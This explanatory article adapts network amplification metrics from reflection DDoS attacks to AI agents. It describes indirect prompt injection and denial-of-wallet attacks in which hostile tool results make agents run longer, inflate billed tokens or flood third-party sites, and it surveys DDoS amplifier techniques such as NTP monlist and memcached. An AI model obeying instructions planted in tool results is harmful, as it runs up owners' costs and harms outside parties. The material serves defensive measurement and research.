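# Measuring attacker amplification in AI agents with metrics from reflection attacks

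## Reflection, amplification and AI agents: the background

In an amplification attack, a small input from an attacker produces a much larger effect on a victim. Since 2014, network engineers have measured the strength of such attacks in floods of internet traffic by dividing the amount of traffic that reaches the victim by the amount the attacker sent. AI agents show a similar imbalance. An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses actions, calls outside programs (tools), reads the results and decides when to stop. A single hostile web page among those results can set off dozens of further model calls, a large bill, a burst of requests to somebody else's website or a harmful act. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to apply the network ratio to agents. How well it applies depends on how closely agents resemble the network systems it was designed for.

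### The network case

A reflection attack involves an attacker, a public server and a victim. It exploits the User Datagram Protocol (UDP), a basic method of sending data over the internet. Each packet carries a source address, like the return address on an envelope, but UDP does not check that the address is genuine. *UDP-Based Amplification Attacks*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), explains that the attacker sends the server a request with the victim's address as the source, so the server sends the victim a reply it did not request.

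*Amplification Hell* (Rossow, 2014) examined fourteen protocols open to this abuse and described past attacks. In March 2013, for example, attackers aimed 300 gigabits per second of traffic at Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam. They sent small requests to thousands of openly accessible servers of the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of addresses, and each server sent several kilobytes to the victim. The attacker in Rossow's model only uses a service that is open to anyone, and does not control the servers and cannot reconfigure them.

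Reflection determines who is hit, and amplification determines how much larger the effect is than the cause. Either can occur alone. Rossow left ECHO and ISAKMP off his list because he found no way to make their replies larger than the requests, although both protocols will send replies to a forged address. Reflection without amplification is still somewhat useful to an attacker because it hides where the traffic comes from and spreads it over many sources.

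*Denial of Wallet* (Kelly, Glavin and Barrett, 2021) describes the "billion laughs" attack as an example of amplification without reflection. A short XML document defines ten terms, each after the first made of ten copies of the one before, and a program that reads the file expands it into a billion copies of the first term. The attacker forges no address, and the machine that expands the file is itself the victim.

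The standard network measure of amplification, the bandwidth amplification factor, divides the payload bytes that an amplifier sends to the victim by the payload bytes that the attacker sent to the amplifier. This definition assumes reflection, because it treats the amplifier and the victim as different machines, but with AI agents they are often the same machine.

### How an agent runs, and what it costs

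*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by one of the engineers behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the cycle. The agent program assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The program carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt, now longer, back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message without requesting another tool call.

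With Codex, the provider's server doesn't store the conversation, so each model call must include whatever the model needs from earlier steps. Other agents store the conversation on the provider's server, but the input of later calls can still include earlier tool results and, as with Codex, the customer pays for them.

Providers count and bill text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that output tokens usually cost the most, followed by fresh input and then cached input. Output costs the most because the model has to generate it one token at a time. Cached input is text that the provider has already processed in an earlier call and can partly reuse.

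An ordinary document search shows how the history builds up. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) traced such a search call by call in *Persistent Billable State*, but the numbers below are round and illustrative. Suppose the instructions, tool list and question take up 1,000 tokens, each page of search results adds 500, and the model's own requests are short enough to ignore.

| Model call | What the model reads | Input tokens | What it returns |
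|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, tool list, question | 1,000 | A request for page 1 of the results |
| 2 | The same, plus page 1 | 1,500 | A request for page 2 |
| 3 | The same, plus pages 1 and 2 | 2,000 | The answer, with no tool call, so the loop ends |

The user pays for 4,500 input tokens, although the conversation never contained more than 2,000, because page 1 is billed twice and the opening material three times. In Zhang and colleagues' general formula, N calls with an opening prompt of P tokens and results of T tokens each use N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls. Making twenty calls in the same search, not quite seven times as many, would use 115,000 input tokens, more than twenty-five times as many. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting the cost of a run while it is under way, therefore tracks both the number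 of remaining calls and the input length of each.

Caching and compaction limit the effects of this growth. Caching lets the provider avoid most of the repeated computation, and Bolin writes that with cache hits the work of running the model grows linearly rather than quadratically. The customer still pays for the cached tokens at the discounted rate. Compaction limits the input to a single call. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when it passes a set threshold. Compaction does not limit the number of calls.

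*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex in daily work. One user request led on average to 8.8 model calls and 10.8 tool calls. For each newly processed input token, the models re-read about 22 tokens of cached history. This re-reading made up 59.5% of the total cost, even though cached tokens were priced at roughly a tenth of the rate for new ones. The median session cost $0.61, the mean was $9.70, and the 99th percentile was $178, about 290 times the median. None of these sessions involved an attacker, so a large multiple does not by itself show that an attack took place.

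An agent's total resource use depends on when its loop ends as well as on how much each turn uses. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways of ending the loop. Some agents ask their own model whether the task is complete. Others, including Codex, stop when the model replies without calling another tool. A third group relies on an outside check, such as a software test or a person's approval, which is more robust but works only where someone can verify the output objectively. According to the paper, most production systems use one of the first two methods. In both, the model decides whether to stop after reading the tool results, so outside text can affect how long an agent runs as well as what it does. An execution cap, which is a fixed limit on steps, calls, time or spending, does not depend on the model's judgement.

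### Hostile content and denial of wallet

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a tool result. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 on applications built around language models. The attack is possible because a model receives its legitimate instructions and the content it reads in the same stream of text, and does not reliably distinguish them. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes a typical case in which a user sets a legitimate task and the agent consults an outside source while working on it. The attacker controls part of that source and does not need to contact the agent.

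How often indirect prompt injection works depends heavily on the model and the setting. For *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models of the 2025 generation. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attacks, which a stranger planting text on a website could not do, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

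Prompt injection on the public web has been milder so far. Google searched an archive of web pages for injected instructions and found that many of the hits were research papers and educational posts about them. Most of the real injections were pranks and experiments by individual site owners, according to the findings quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*, although malicious ones grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Gavish (2026), of Google's security team, writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

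The term "denial of wallet" describes an attacker's aim, which is to run up the victim's bill, rather than a method such as injection. It comes from serverless computing, a form of cloud hosting in which customers upload small functions and pay for the time each one runs. An ordinary denial-of-service attack floods a service until it stops responding. A serverless platform handles the flood by starting more copies of the function, so the service stays up and the customer pays for the extra copies. Kelly and colleagues defined the attack as the intentional, mass and continual invocation of such functions to the point of financial exhaustion. The phrase had already appeared in a report by the Open Web Application Security Project, and in 2021 Kelly and colleagues knew of no publicly recorded case.

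They also noticed that the obvious defence, a limit on requests or running time, caps the bill but lets an attacker use up the allowance and shut out legitimate users. Agents have the same problem. An attacker can exhaust a session's budget and interrupt the task, but without a budget the spending continues.

Agents make the attacker's job easier in one respect, because an agent's own program resends whatever it has retained, whereas the serverless attacker has to keep sending requests. Zhang and colleagues tested this in eight small sessions of a three-page document search, leaving the user's task and the tool's description unchanged. In one session they added 400 superfluous tokens to the first result only, and the reported input for the next three calls was 404, 407 and 404 tokens higher than in an ordinary session. When they made the same addition to every result, the excess rose from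 404 to 812 to 1,214. When the agent's program removed the addition before the next call, the final difference shrank to eight tokens or fewer. The agent completed the task in all eight sessions. The experiment was very small, and unexplained jumps in token counts made two sessions useless for this comparison, but the increases match what the formula predicts.

A tool result can thus raise the bill while leaving the agent on task and containing no false information. Defences designed to detect a hijacked goal or stolen data may have nothing to detect. MITRE's public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems lists driving up a victim's costs, which it calls *Cost Harvesting*, separately from hijacking the victim's computing resources for the attacker's own purposes.

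### Who plays which part

The three network roles fit an agent, but they do not always fall to three different parties.

| Case | Amplifier | Victim | Reflection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood through a public server | The server | The machine whose address the attacker forged | Yes |
| Hostile tool result prolongs a run or swells its history | The agent | The agent's owner, who pays | No |
| Hostile input makes an agent send many requests to a website | The agent | The website's operator | Yes |
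| One agent passes hostile content to others | Each agent that passes it on | The other agents and their owners | Yes, and victims can become amplifiers |

Denial of wallet against an agent usually belongs in the second row, because it is structurally closer to the billion-laughs file than to the attack on Spamhaus. An owner who pays for the excess has both a motive and the means to limit it, while the operator of an open DNS server may barely notice the flood passing through. The network analogy holds best in the third row. One example is a flaw in ChatGPT's web crawler, which Qrator's *How ChatGPT accidentally became a DDoS weapon* likens to a reflection attack. Even there, the attacker gets the agent or crawler to contact the target instead of forging a return address.

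Amplification is also harder to calculate for agents. A DNS server sends the victim nothing until a forged request arrives, so all the traffic it then sends can be attributed to the attack. An agent would have made some calls and spent some money even without an attack. Measuring the attack's effect therefore requires a baseline from a benign run, which uses the same or a similar task without the hostile input.

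It is also not obvious what to count as the attacker's input. The user starts the task, and most of the first prompt is text the attacker did not write. Zhang and colleagues warn against treating a user request of a few tokens as the attacker's input. A planted page also takes the same effort to write whether one agent reads it or a thousand do.

Researchers have counted four kinds of effect: tokens and their cost, the steps and tool calls in a run, requests that reach outside parties, and the attack's spread to other agents or the harm it does. An attack can increase one of these without increasing the others. In one scenario from Dziemian and colleagues, the attacker tries to make an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. This takes one extra tool call and hardly any extra tokens, so an amplification factor computed from token cost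 would be close to 1, even though the user would miss the deadline.

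## How network researchers measure amplification

In a 2014 study, Rossow defined the bandwidth amplification factor (BAF) as the ratio of payload bytes out to payload bytes in. He also defined a packet amplification factor (PAF), the same ratio counted in packets.

The payload is the content of a UDP packet without its headers, which carry addresses and other delivery information. Rossow counted only payload bytes so that his figures would stay valid if the surrounding protocols changed, for example from version 4 of the Internet Protocol (IPv4) to version 6.

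Leaving packet headers out of the count makes the factor larger than the actual growth in traffic, especially when the request is tiny. CharGen, an obsolete service that answers any packet with a string of characters, is an extreme case. Rossow sent CharGen servers a single byte and received 358.8 bytes on average, which gives a BAF of 358.8. But every packet carries at least 28 bytes of IPv4 and UDP headers. If we count those in both directions, the ratio falls to about 13.

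The same services can also rank differently by bytes than by packets. CharGen answers one packet with one packet, so its PAF is 1. SSDP, which devices use to announce themselves on a local network, sends a separate packet for each service a device offers. Rossow measured a PAF of 9.92 for SSDP but a lower BAF than CharGen's, at 30.8. CharGen is therefore better for filling a victim's connection, while SSDP may be better for overloading equipment that has to handle every packet. Cloudflare (2026), which filters attack traffic for a large part of the web, reports that attackers target both connection capacity and packet handling.

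### The time servers

The highest amplification factor in Rossow's study came from the Network Time Protocol (NTP), which computers use to set their clocks. Ordinary time requests produce little amplification, but many time servers also answered a diagnostic command called monlist, which returns a list of the computers that recently contacted the server. The request was 8 bytes, and the response could contain up to 100 UDP packets with 440 bytes of payload each, so the maximum factor was 100 × 440 ÷ 8 = 5,500.

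The average amplification factor over all the servers was 556.9, about a tenth of the ceiling, because a server can only list the clients it has had. The average answer was about 4,455 bytes, enough to fill ten datagrams. The tenth of the servers with the largest answers had an average amplification factor of 4,670, equivalent to 85 of the possible 100 datagrams.

Rossow's table gives these servers a PAF of 3.84, which is hard to reconcile with the byte count because four datagrams of 440 bytes cannot hold 4,455 bytes. In *1000 days of UDP amplification DDoS attacks*, Thomas, Clayton and Beresford reproduce his figures but give a PAF of 10.61, which fits much better and is probably right.

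### Averages and the worst tenth

Rossow points out that an attacker can measure each amplifier's amplification factor beforehand and use only those with the highest factors, so an average over all amplifiers may understate the danger. He therefore reported averages for all amplifiers, for the half with the highest factors, and for the top tenth.

| Service | BAF, all | BAF, worst half | BAF, worst tenth | Estimated amplifiers |
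|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTP time servers | 556.9 | 1,083.2 | 4,670.0 | 1,451,000 |
| DNS open resolvers | 28.7 | 41.2 | 64.1 | 7,782,000 |
| Sality botnet | 37.3 | 37.9 | 38.4 | 12,714 |
| CharGen | 358.8 | Not reported | Not reported | 89,000 |

Choosing among amplifiers helps an attacker more when their responses vary in size. Many open resolvers, which are DNS servers that look up names for anyone, limited their answers to 512 bytes, while others allowed 4,096, so an attacker could gain by choosing the ones with the higher limit. Members of the Sality botnet, a network of infected computers under an attacker's control, return nearly identical lists of files to install when asked, so an attacker gains almost nothing by choosing among them.

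For the time servers, the three averages imply that the worst tenth produced about 84% of all the bytes returned. The next 40% of servers had an average factor of roughly 187, and the remaining half averaged about 31. Hardly any of the servers are therefore close to the overall average of 556.9. That average is a good estimate of what an attacker would get by using all the servers equally, but it underestimates what an attacker could get by choosing the worst ones.

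Rossow gave no subset figures for CharGen because his scan found only 34 servers. The most common answer was 74 bytes long, while a few servers returned as many as 1,472. The worst tenth would have been three machines, so the result would have depended on which three the sample included. He withheld the figures for QOTD, a similar service that returns a quotation, for the same reason. The choice of server can still matter for CharGen. Rossow later examined an internet provider's traffic and found four CharGen servers that attackers were using, with amplification factors from 318 to 1,395.

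### Counting the amplifiers

A high factor is of limited use to an attacker if few machines offer it, because each amplifier can send only as much traffic as its connection carries. Rossow therefore also counted the available amplifiers. Quake 3 game servers had an average BAF of 63.9, but he found only 1,059 of them. BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, had a BAF of 3.8 but more than five million potential amplifiers.

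His counting method depended on how each service was organised. For services that listen at a standard port, he scanned a random sample of one million addresses out of the 2.6 billion then in use and multiplied the number of hits by 2,600. The 34 CharGen servers he found gave an estimate of 89,000. The estimate of 32,000 for QOTD must come from about a dozen hits, so sampling error alone could easily move it by 30% in either direction. The estimates in the millions come from hundreds or thousands of hits and are much more precise.

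File-sharing networks and botnets have no standard port to scan, but their members keep lists of one another. Rossow started with ten known members, queried them for their neighbours, queried those neighbours for theirs, and stopped after an hour. His program was still finding new members, so these counts are lower bounds. For games, he queried the central servers where operators register their game servers. Registration was optional, so the true numbers were probably slightly higher.

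The machine count and the amplification factor also have to refer to the same machines. Rossow found 255,819 authoritative DNS servers, which hold the official records for particular domains. His factor of 54.6 comes only from the 1,404 that used DNSSEC, an extension that adds long cryptographic signatures to the answers. Multiplying 54.6 by the traffic of all 255,819 would badly overstate the potential attack traffic.

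Neither ratio includes the effort of finding amplifiers. This hardly matters for network attacks, since Rossow calculated that an attacker with a fast scanner could locate 100,000 time servers in a little over three minutes. The number of available amplifiers is very important, because millions of them can together send a lot of traffic even if each one's replies are strictly limited.

These figures go out of date as operators repair their machines. Politowicz (2024), in *Amplification Detection*, used Rossow's definition of BAF when he tested servers in Sweden ten years later. Almost none of the 48,814 time servers on his list still answered monlist, but other diagnostic commands gave factors between 6 and 92. Some recursive DNS resolvers had factors above 100, higher than the average Rossow had measured for the worst tenth of resolvers. To interpret a factor, a reader therefore needs to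 know the protocol, the request, the group of servers and the date.

### Observing real attacks

The factor and the count describe what attackers could do, so Rossow also set up bait services in the summer of 2013 and monitored them for four weeks to see what attackers were doing. He ran game servers populated with computer-controlled players, added a time server to a public pool, shared popular files and infected isolated virtual machines with botnet software. Attackers used his CharGen bait once, 14 minutes after a host first discovered it, and his Quake 3 bait seven times. They used none of the file-sharing or botnet baits, even though the botnets had factors of around 40.

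Rossow also examined two darknets, which are ranges of unused addresses. No legitimate traffic should arrive there, so much of what does comes from people scanning. The scanners were looking for DNS, CharGen, SNMP (a protocol for monitoring devices) and NetBios (a Windows naming service). Some of the DNS scans came from security researchers, so a scan is weaker evidence of an attacker than an attack on a bait. He found no requests for NTP's monlist command, although it had the highest amplification factor of any command he tested. He could inspect full packets only in the smaller darknet, which had 32 addresses, but NTP was also missing from the twenty most scanned ports in the larger one.

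Rossow used the amplification ratio to detect attacks in 12 days of traffic records from a European internet provider with about a million users. The records covered one packet in every hundred. He flagged a user as a possible victim when a server had sent them at least 100,000 bytes and more than 1,000 times as much as they had sent to it. He found 15 attacks this way. The largest averaged 711 megabits per second and came from 330 amplifiers over about three hours. The provider's security team knew of no attack that the method had missed.

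Detecting the amplifiers was harder, because they also send large answers to small requests from ordinary clients. Rossow lowered the threshold to a factor of five and required at least 10 megabytes of outgoing traffic. His method wrongly flagged four DNS servers that were repeating their queries to a mail provider whose own servers were losing packets. Ordinary file downloads at the baits set off another eight false alerts, so even in networks, a high ratio observed from outside does not prove an attack.

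Baits raise an ethical problem because they must work as amplifiers to attract attackers, and may then take part in real attacks. Rossow limited each bait to one megabit per second and blocked traffic to a victim as soon as he noticed an attack. He admitted that he could not completely avoid taking part in attacks.

Thomas and colleagues set stricter limits. Their baits answered only the first few packets from an address, enough for a scanner to register them as usable. After more than a handful, the bait classified the address as a victim's, stopped answering and alerted a central server, which instructed all the other baits to do the same. The researchers argue that the experiment slightly reduced the traffic reaching victims, since the baits absorbed requests that would otherwise have gone to real amplifiers. In nearly three years they received six complaints.

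### What longer observation found

Thomas and colleagues ran their baits for 1,010 days from July 2014, with a median of 65 in operation, and recorded 5.18 million attacks. Half of the attacks ended within 11 minutes and 90% within 36. Booters dominated the results. These websites sell cheap attacks, mainly to people who want to knock other players out of online games.

Rossow had seen no attacks through time servers (NTP) in his 2013 data, but he worried that attackers would discover them. The measurements showed that NTP had become the dominant protocol for reflection attacks by mid-2015. Over the whole period, it accounted for 51.7% of the attacks and 93.2% of the packets that reached the baits, compared with 19.4% and 0.7% for DNS.

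The packets a honeypot receives are requests from attackers, so they belong in the denominator of the amplification factor. A honeypot that does not reply cannot be used to measure how much traffic real amplifiers sent to the victim. Thomas and colleagues printed Rossow's amplification factors next to their own counts instead of measuring new ones.

Thomas and colleagues' count also depends on how they defined an attack. They required at least one bait to receive more than five packets, with no gap longer than 15 minutes. AmpPot, another network of baits, required 100 packets and allowed gaps of up to an hour. Thomas and colleagues could check part of their error because some baits received packets for services they did not offer, and so could not have taken part in an attack. Such cases made up about 3.3% of the events classified as attacks.

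To estimate how many attacks they had missed, the researchers used ecologists' method for counting fish. Suppose one group of baits records 800 attacks in a day, another records 600, and 480 appear in both. The second group has recorded 60% of the attacks the first group recorded. If it records 60% of all attacks, the total must be 800 × 600 ÷ 480 = 1,000. Together the two groups recorded 920 different attacks, or 92% of the estimated total.

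Thomas and colleagues used this method to estimate that their baits recorded between 85.1% and 96.6% of reflection attacks. The calculation assumes that the two groups are independent, so they kept neighbouring baits in the same group. It cannot account for attackers who avoid every bait or take their targets from someone else's list. From spring 2016 there was often too little DNS data to make an estimate.

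*The Age of DDoScovery* (Hiesgen, Nawrocki et al., 2024) compared ten data sets on distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a victim from many machines at once. No two series for reflection attacks showed similar trends over the whole period from 2019 to mid-2023. In 2023, AmpPot and the baits that Thomas and colleagues designed showed opposite trends. Observers using the same general method can evidently get different results depending on where they are located and where they set their thresholds.

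### Where the ratio breaks down

A ratio of one answer to one request does not describe well some of the attacks that researchers have found since 2014. The first large example was attacks through memcached, a program that keeps frequently used data in memory to speed up websites. Cloudflare's *Memcrashed* described a sudden increase in these attacks in February 2018. Tom's Hardware's *Large DDoS Amplification Attacks Now Possible Via Memcached Servers* cites Cloudflare's finding that 15-byte requests produced answers 10,000 to 51,200 times as large. Schneier on Security's *New DDoS Reflection-Attack Variant* (2018) called it by far the biggest amplification method attackers had used until then. An attack on 28 February reached 1.3 terabits per second, according to Akamai's *Memcached Reflection Attacks*.

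The ratio here does not count the bytes an attacker may first send to store a large item on the server before requesting it in the victim's name. At a factor of 51,200, a 15-byte request returns 768,000 bytes. If the attacker had to upload all of those bytes beforehand, the overall factor would be only about 1 after the first request, about 980 after 1,000 requests to the same server, and about 34,000 after 100,000. The published figure is the limit that the attacker approaches by reusing the stored item.

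Akamai's brochure put the potential factor at 500,000. Tom's Hardware gives the maximum answer as one megabyte, which is about 70,000 times the size of a 15-byte request, so a single answer cannot produce Akamai's figure. Claims about "potential" amplification should state their assumptions, just as measurements should.

Bock, Alaraj and colleagues (2021), in *Weaponizing Middleboxes for TCP Reflected Amplification*, found machines whose amplification factor, unlike memcached's, is unlimited, because they keep sending traffic indefinitely after the attacker has sent a fixed number of bytes. Rossow had excluded the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) from his study because its opening exchange of messages normally prevents an attacker with a forged address from triggering a large response. But middleboxes, devices such as firewalls and national censorship systems that inspect traffic as it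 passes, do not always follow the protocol. Some send a large notice that a page is blocked even though no connection has been established.

Bock and colleagues scanned the whole IPv4 internet 35 times and kept the highest amplification factor for each address. The factors ranged from below 1 to more than 100 million. China's national system had a factor of about 1.5 and Saudi Arabia's about 20, while hundreds of individual addresses exceeded the figure for memcached. The highest values count only the traffic that had arrived when the scan stopped recording, and some of the streams lasted for days.

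They identified two causes. In some cases, a routing error sends the attacker's packet in a loop, and the packet triggers the middlebox on every pass. A counter in each packet normally ends the loop after at most 255 steps, but a few loops did not reduce the counter. In other cases, the victim's computer sustains the attack by correctly rejecting the unexpected packet, because the middlebox answers each rejection with another copy of the notice. The denominator then includes only the attacker's bytes, which are a tiny part of the input that keeps the exchange going.

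For a stream that never ends, the factor depends on how long someone measures it. If an amplifier sends r bytes per second and the attacker sent a bytes to start it, the factor after t seconds is r × t ÷ a. Bock and colleagues give the example of an endless stream limited to 64 kilobits, or 8,000 bytes, per second. Suppose 100 bytes were enough to start it. After 11 minutes its factor would exceed memcached's, and after a day it would be almost seven million. The victim would still receive only 64 kilobits per second, which most connections could easily handle.

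Bock and colleagues conclude that the amplification factor starts to fail as a metric in such cases, and that the maximum bandwidth an attacker can obtain would be a better measure. Their argument is convincing if the question is how much damage an attack can do. But they could not measure the maximum, because that would have meant saturating other people's networks. The factor is popular partly because researchers can estimate it from a few harmless packets. Vumetric's *Hackers Begin Weaponizing TCP Middlebox Reflection for Amplified DDoS Attacks* (2022) reported that Akamai detected the first real attacks of this type six months after Bock and colleagues presented their work.

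Loops can also form between two ordinary servers. In *Loopy Hell(ow)*, Pan, Ascheman and Rossow (2024) studied pairs in which each server answers an error message with another error message, and found about 296,000 vulnerable servers. One forged packet can start an exchange that continues indefinitely. The counter that stops routing loops doesn't end the exchange, because each server creates a new packet instead of forwarding the old one.

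In a loop attack, the number of usable pairs matters more than the number of machines. Pan and colleagues counted 5.3 billion potential pairs for DNS, NTP and the file-transfer protocol TFTP. They tested a sample by passing the messages through their own computer, which let them slow or stop the loop at will, and estimated that 87.9% of the pairs would loop. This test shows that a loop exists but doesn't measure how much traffic it could carry at full speed. *Loop DoS* (2024), published by CISPA, the institute where they work, quotes Rossow as saying that nobody was known to have used such an attack.

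A defender can learn very little about the size of an attack from an infinite factor. A useful report would give the rate of traffic, the length of the measurement and what ended it. The same applies to an AI agent without an execution cap, since any measured factor would depend partly on when the tester stopped the run.

### Reflection attacks in 2025 and 2026

Reflection attacks have become less common relative to direct attacks, in which the attacker's own machines send packets straight to the victim. Hiesgen and colleagues found that reflection attacks rose in 2020 and fell in 2021 in all five of their main data sources. In data from Netscout, a company that monitors attacks for several hundred internet providers, direct attacks overtook reflection attacks in the second quarter of 2021 and stayed ahead. Netscout attributed a further 17% fall in reflection attacks in 2022 to network operators'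 efforts to block forged addresses.

Police action has had a shorter effect. In December 2022, several police forces seized the websites of 48 of the largest booters. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the effects using data from Netscout, the booters themselves and two networks of baits. The seizures reduced attacks worldwide by 20–40%, but for about six weeks at most. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day, though with far fewer visitors.

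The biggest recent floods have come mainly from botnets. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) describes one called Aisuru, with an estimated one to four million infected machines, whose attacks routinely exceeded one terabit per second. An attacker with that many machines has little need for amplification. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* says that by the end of the year the record had reached 31.4 terabits per second and the number of attacks had more than doubled.

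Cloudflare's report on the first half of 2026 described a shift back towards reflection and amplification, but the evidence is mixed. Much of it is a rise in DNS floods, from 25.7% to 40.0% of network-layer attacks between the first and second quarters. But the report defines a DNS flood as a botnet sending queries directly to the victim's DNS servers, which involves neither reflection nor amplification. The 580% increase in attacks through CLDAP, a directory protocol that attackers do use for reflection, is better evidence. These attacks became the third most common type in the second quarter.

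Cloudflare (2026) found that in the third quarter CLDAP fell to 0.05% of attacks, while DNS amplification grew by 215% to 3.43%. Together they made up about 630,000 of the 18.2 million network-layer attacks that the company blocked that quarter. Traffic linked to Mirai, a family of botnets built from household devices, made up 46.5% of the bytes. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks. After reading 24 industry reports of this kind, Hiesgen and colleagues complained that none clearly explained how attacks were identified and that some used selected numbers to make the threat look larger.

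Even so, a small share of the total can overwhelm a server or website. Cloudflare considers 100 megabits per second enough. An attacker with an ordinary home connection could produce that much payload by sending about 3.5 megabits per second to open DNS resolvers, given Rossow's average amplification factor of 28.7 for them.

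## Tokens and money

The tokens billed to an agent's owner are the closest equivalent to the bytes in a network flood. Researchers have measured input tokens, output tokens, both combined, and dollars, and have divided each by different baselines. Published amplification factors range from single digits to more than 14,000, and much of that range comes from what researchers chose to count.

### How retained results compound

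An agent that keeps every tool result re-reads it at each later call. With an opening prompt of P tokens and results of T tokens each, N calls therefore have a total input of

N × P + N(N − 1)/2 × T.

With P = 500, T = 1,000 and N = 10, the opening prompt adds 5,000 input tokens and the tool results add 45,000, for a total of 50,000. The tools supplied 9,000 tokens, so re-reading multiplied that count by five.

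Zhang and colleagues define the cost amplification factor (CAF) as the total input tokens processed in a session divided by the input tokens in its first model call. In the example, it is 50,000 ÷ 500 = 100. Despite its name, CAF doesn't include prices, and it doesn't count output tokens.

The denominator is the whole first prompt, including the instructions and the list of tools, so a long opening prompt lowers the factor. With P = 10,000 and everything else unchanged, the same ten calls use 145,000 input tokens and the CAF is 14.5. The owner pays for nearly three times as much input, but the factor is 85% lower.

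The CAF measures how much a session grew from its start, including growth the attacker didn't cause, so ordinary work also has a CAF above 1. If the agent in the first example had finished after three calls without the attack, it would have used 4,500 tokens, for a CAF of 9. The attack would then have multiplied token use by about 11, not 100.

### From 1 to 14,293

Zhang and colleagues ran 243 sessions on six families of models. In most of the attacks, the attacker controlled only the results of a tool that the owner had already connected. The highest CAF was 14,293, in a session with Mistral Large. The total number of tokens in that session can't be calculated from the CAF alone, because it also depends on the size of the first call. The total would be 1.4 million if the first call contained 100 tokens and 143 million if it contained 10,000.

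The table gives the results for each family. Four kinds of attack were common to all six families, and the third column shows the lowest and highest medians among those four.

| Model family | Benign median | Attack medians | Highest benign | Highest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6 | 440–5,778 | 208.7 | 11,116 |
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 107–331 | 37.8 | 402 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.3 | 1–119 | 133.2 | 2,437 |
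| Mistral Large | 23.7 | 269–5,561 | 26.4 | 14,293 |
| Nemotron 120B | 55.1 | 1,426–3,847 | 59.3 | 5,750 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.0 | 485–1,011 | 1.0 | 1,461 |

One benign session with GPT-4o had a higher CAF than the median for any of the attacks on Llama. The benign sessions with Qwen had a CAF of exactly 1, meaning they ended after a single model call. These different baselines affect comparisons between models. One attack had a median CAF of 1,011 on Qwen and 1,426 on Nemotron, but dividing by each model's benign median gives 1,011 for Qwen and only 26 for Nemotron. This correction is rough because the benign sessions used a different task from the attacks.

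Results also varied widely when the same attack was repeated. In 11 sessions of one attack on Llama, the median CAF was 1 and the maximum was 2,437, so at least six sessions ended immediately while another ran for a long time. The standard deviation was about three times the mean. A tester who ran this attack only once could have reported a CAF as low as 1 or as high as 2,437.

Most of the variation between models seems to come from how many turns the agent runs for. Across 24 combinations of model family and attack, the CAF correlated at 0.79 with the average number of turns. Zhang and colleagues took 44 recorded attacks and discarded everything after the second, third or fourth turn. This reduced the average CAF of the more susceptible group of models from about four times that of the other group to about 1.5 times.

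The researchers separately calculate each session's cost in dollars by multiplying the input and output tokens of each call by the provider's listed prices and adding up the results. They could do this for the 78 sessions with listed prices, 69 of which were attacks. Of those attacks, 51 cost more than $0.10, a spending limit they had chosen for their own defence, and the most expensive cost $3.404. No benign session cost more than $0.025.

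The median attack cost $0.715, about 51 times as much as the median benign session at $0.014. This is a large increase, but far below the CAF values in the thousands. The median attack also cost much less than the average coding session in *TraceLab*, which was $9.70 with no attacker involved. Such attacks become expensive when they hit many sessions, or when an agent runs unattended with a much higher limit.

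### Keeping, dropping or compressing the history

The CAF combines two effects, since an attack can make each call longer and add more calls. To isolate the effect of keeping old results, Zhang and colleagues ran the same 12 tasks with three versions of an agent. The first kept every tool result in full. The second replaced earlier results with a short note of their source. The third replaced them with brief summaries of the facts, which the agent's program produced without calling a model.

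Each task came in two forms. In one, every result repeated the facts gathered so far and added irrelevant material, so the agent could safely forget earlier results. In the other, each result contained a record that the agent would need at the end. With two providers, Mistral and Groq, this made 144 planned sessions.

When the agent didn't need earlier results, keeping them all with Mistral cost 35.9% more than dropping them and 30.0% more than compressing them. With Groq, it cost 22.3% and 21.2% more. When the agent did need them, only 2 of 12 tasks succeeded with each provider after the results were dropped. With compression, 10 tasks succeeded with one provider and 11 with the other, about as many as when everything was kept.

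These percentages are far smaller than a CAF in the thousands because the tasks had only three tool steps, too few for the quadratic term to grow. The extra cost in the experiment was about a hundredth of a cent per session. In the ten-call example above, an agent that kept every result would read 50,000 input tokens, 3.6 times the 14,000 it would read if it kept only the latest. In a comparison that held both attacked and benign runs to four turns, the attacks raised the cost by 31% at most. Retained history makes each additional call more expensive, but the very large factors also require an attack that prolongs the run.

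The results are also evidence against the simplest defence, deleting a tool's output once the agent has read it. Compressing the output looks much better, but the tasks were short and had exact answers that a program could check. An agent summarising a long contract or a bug report may not know in advance which facts to keep.

### Correct answers at 658 times the output

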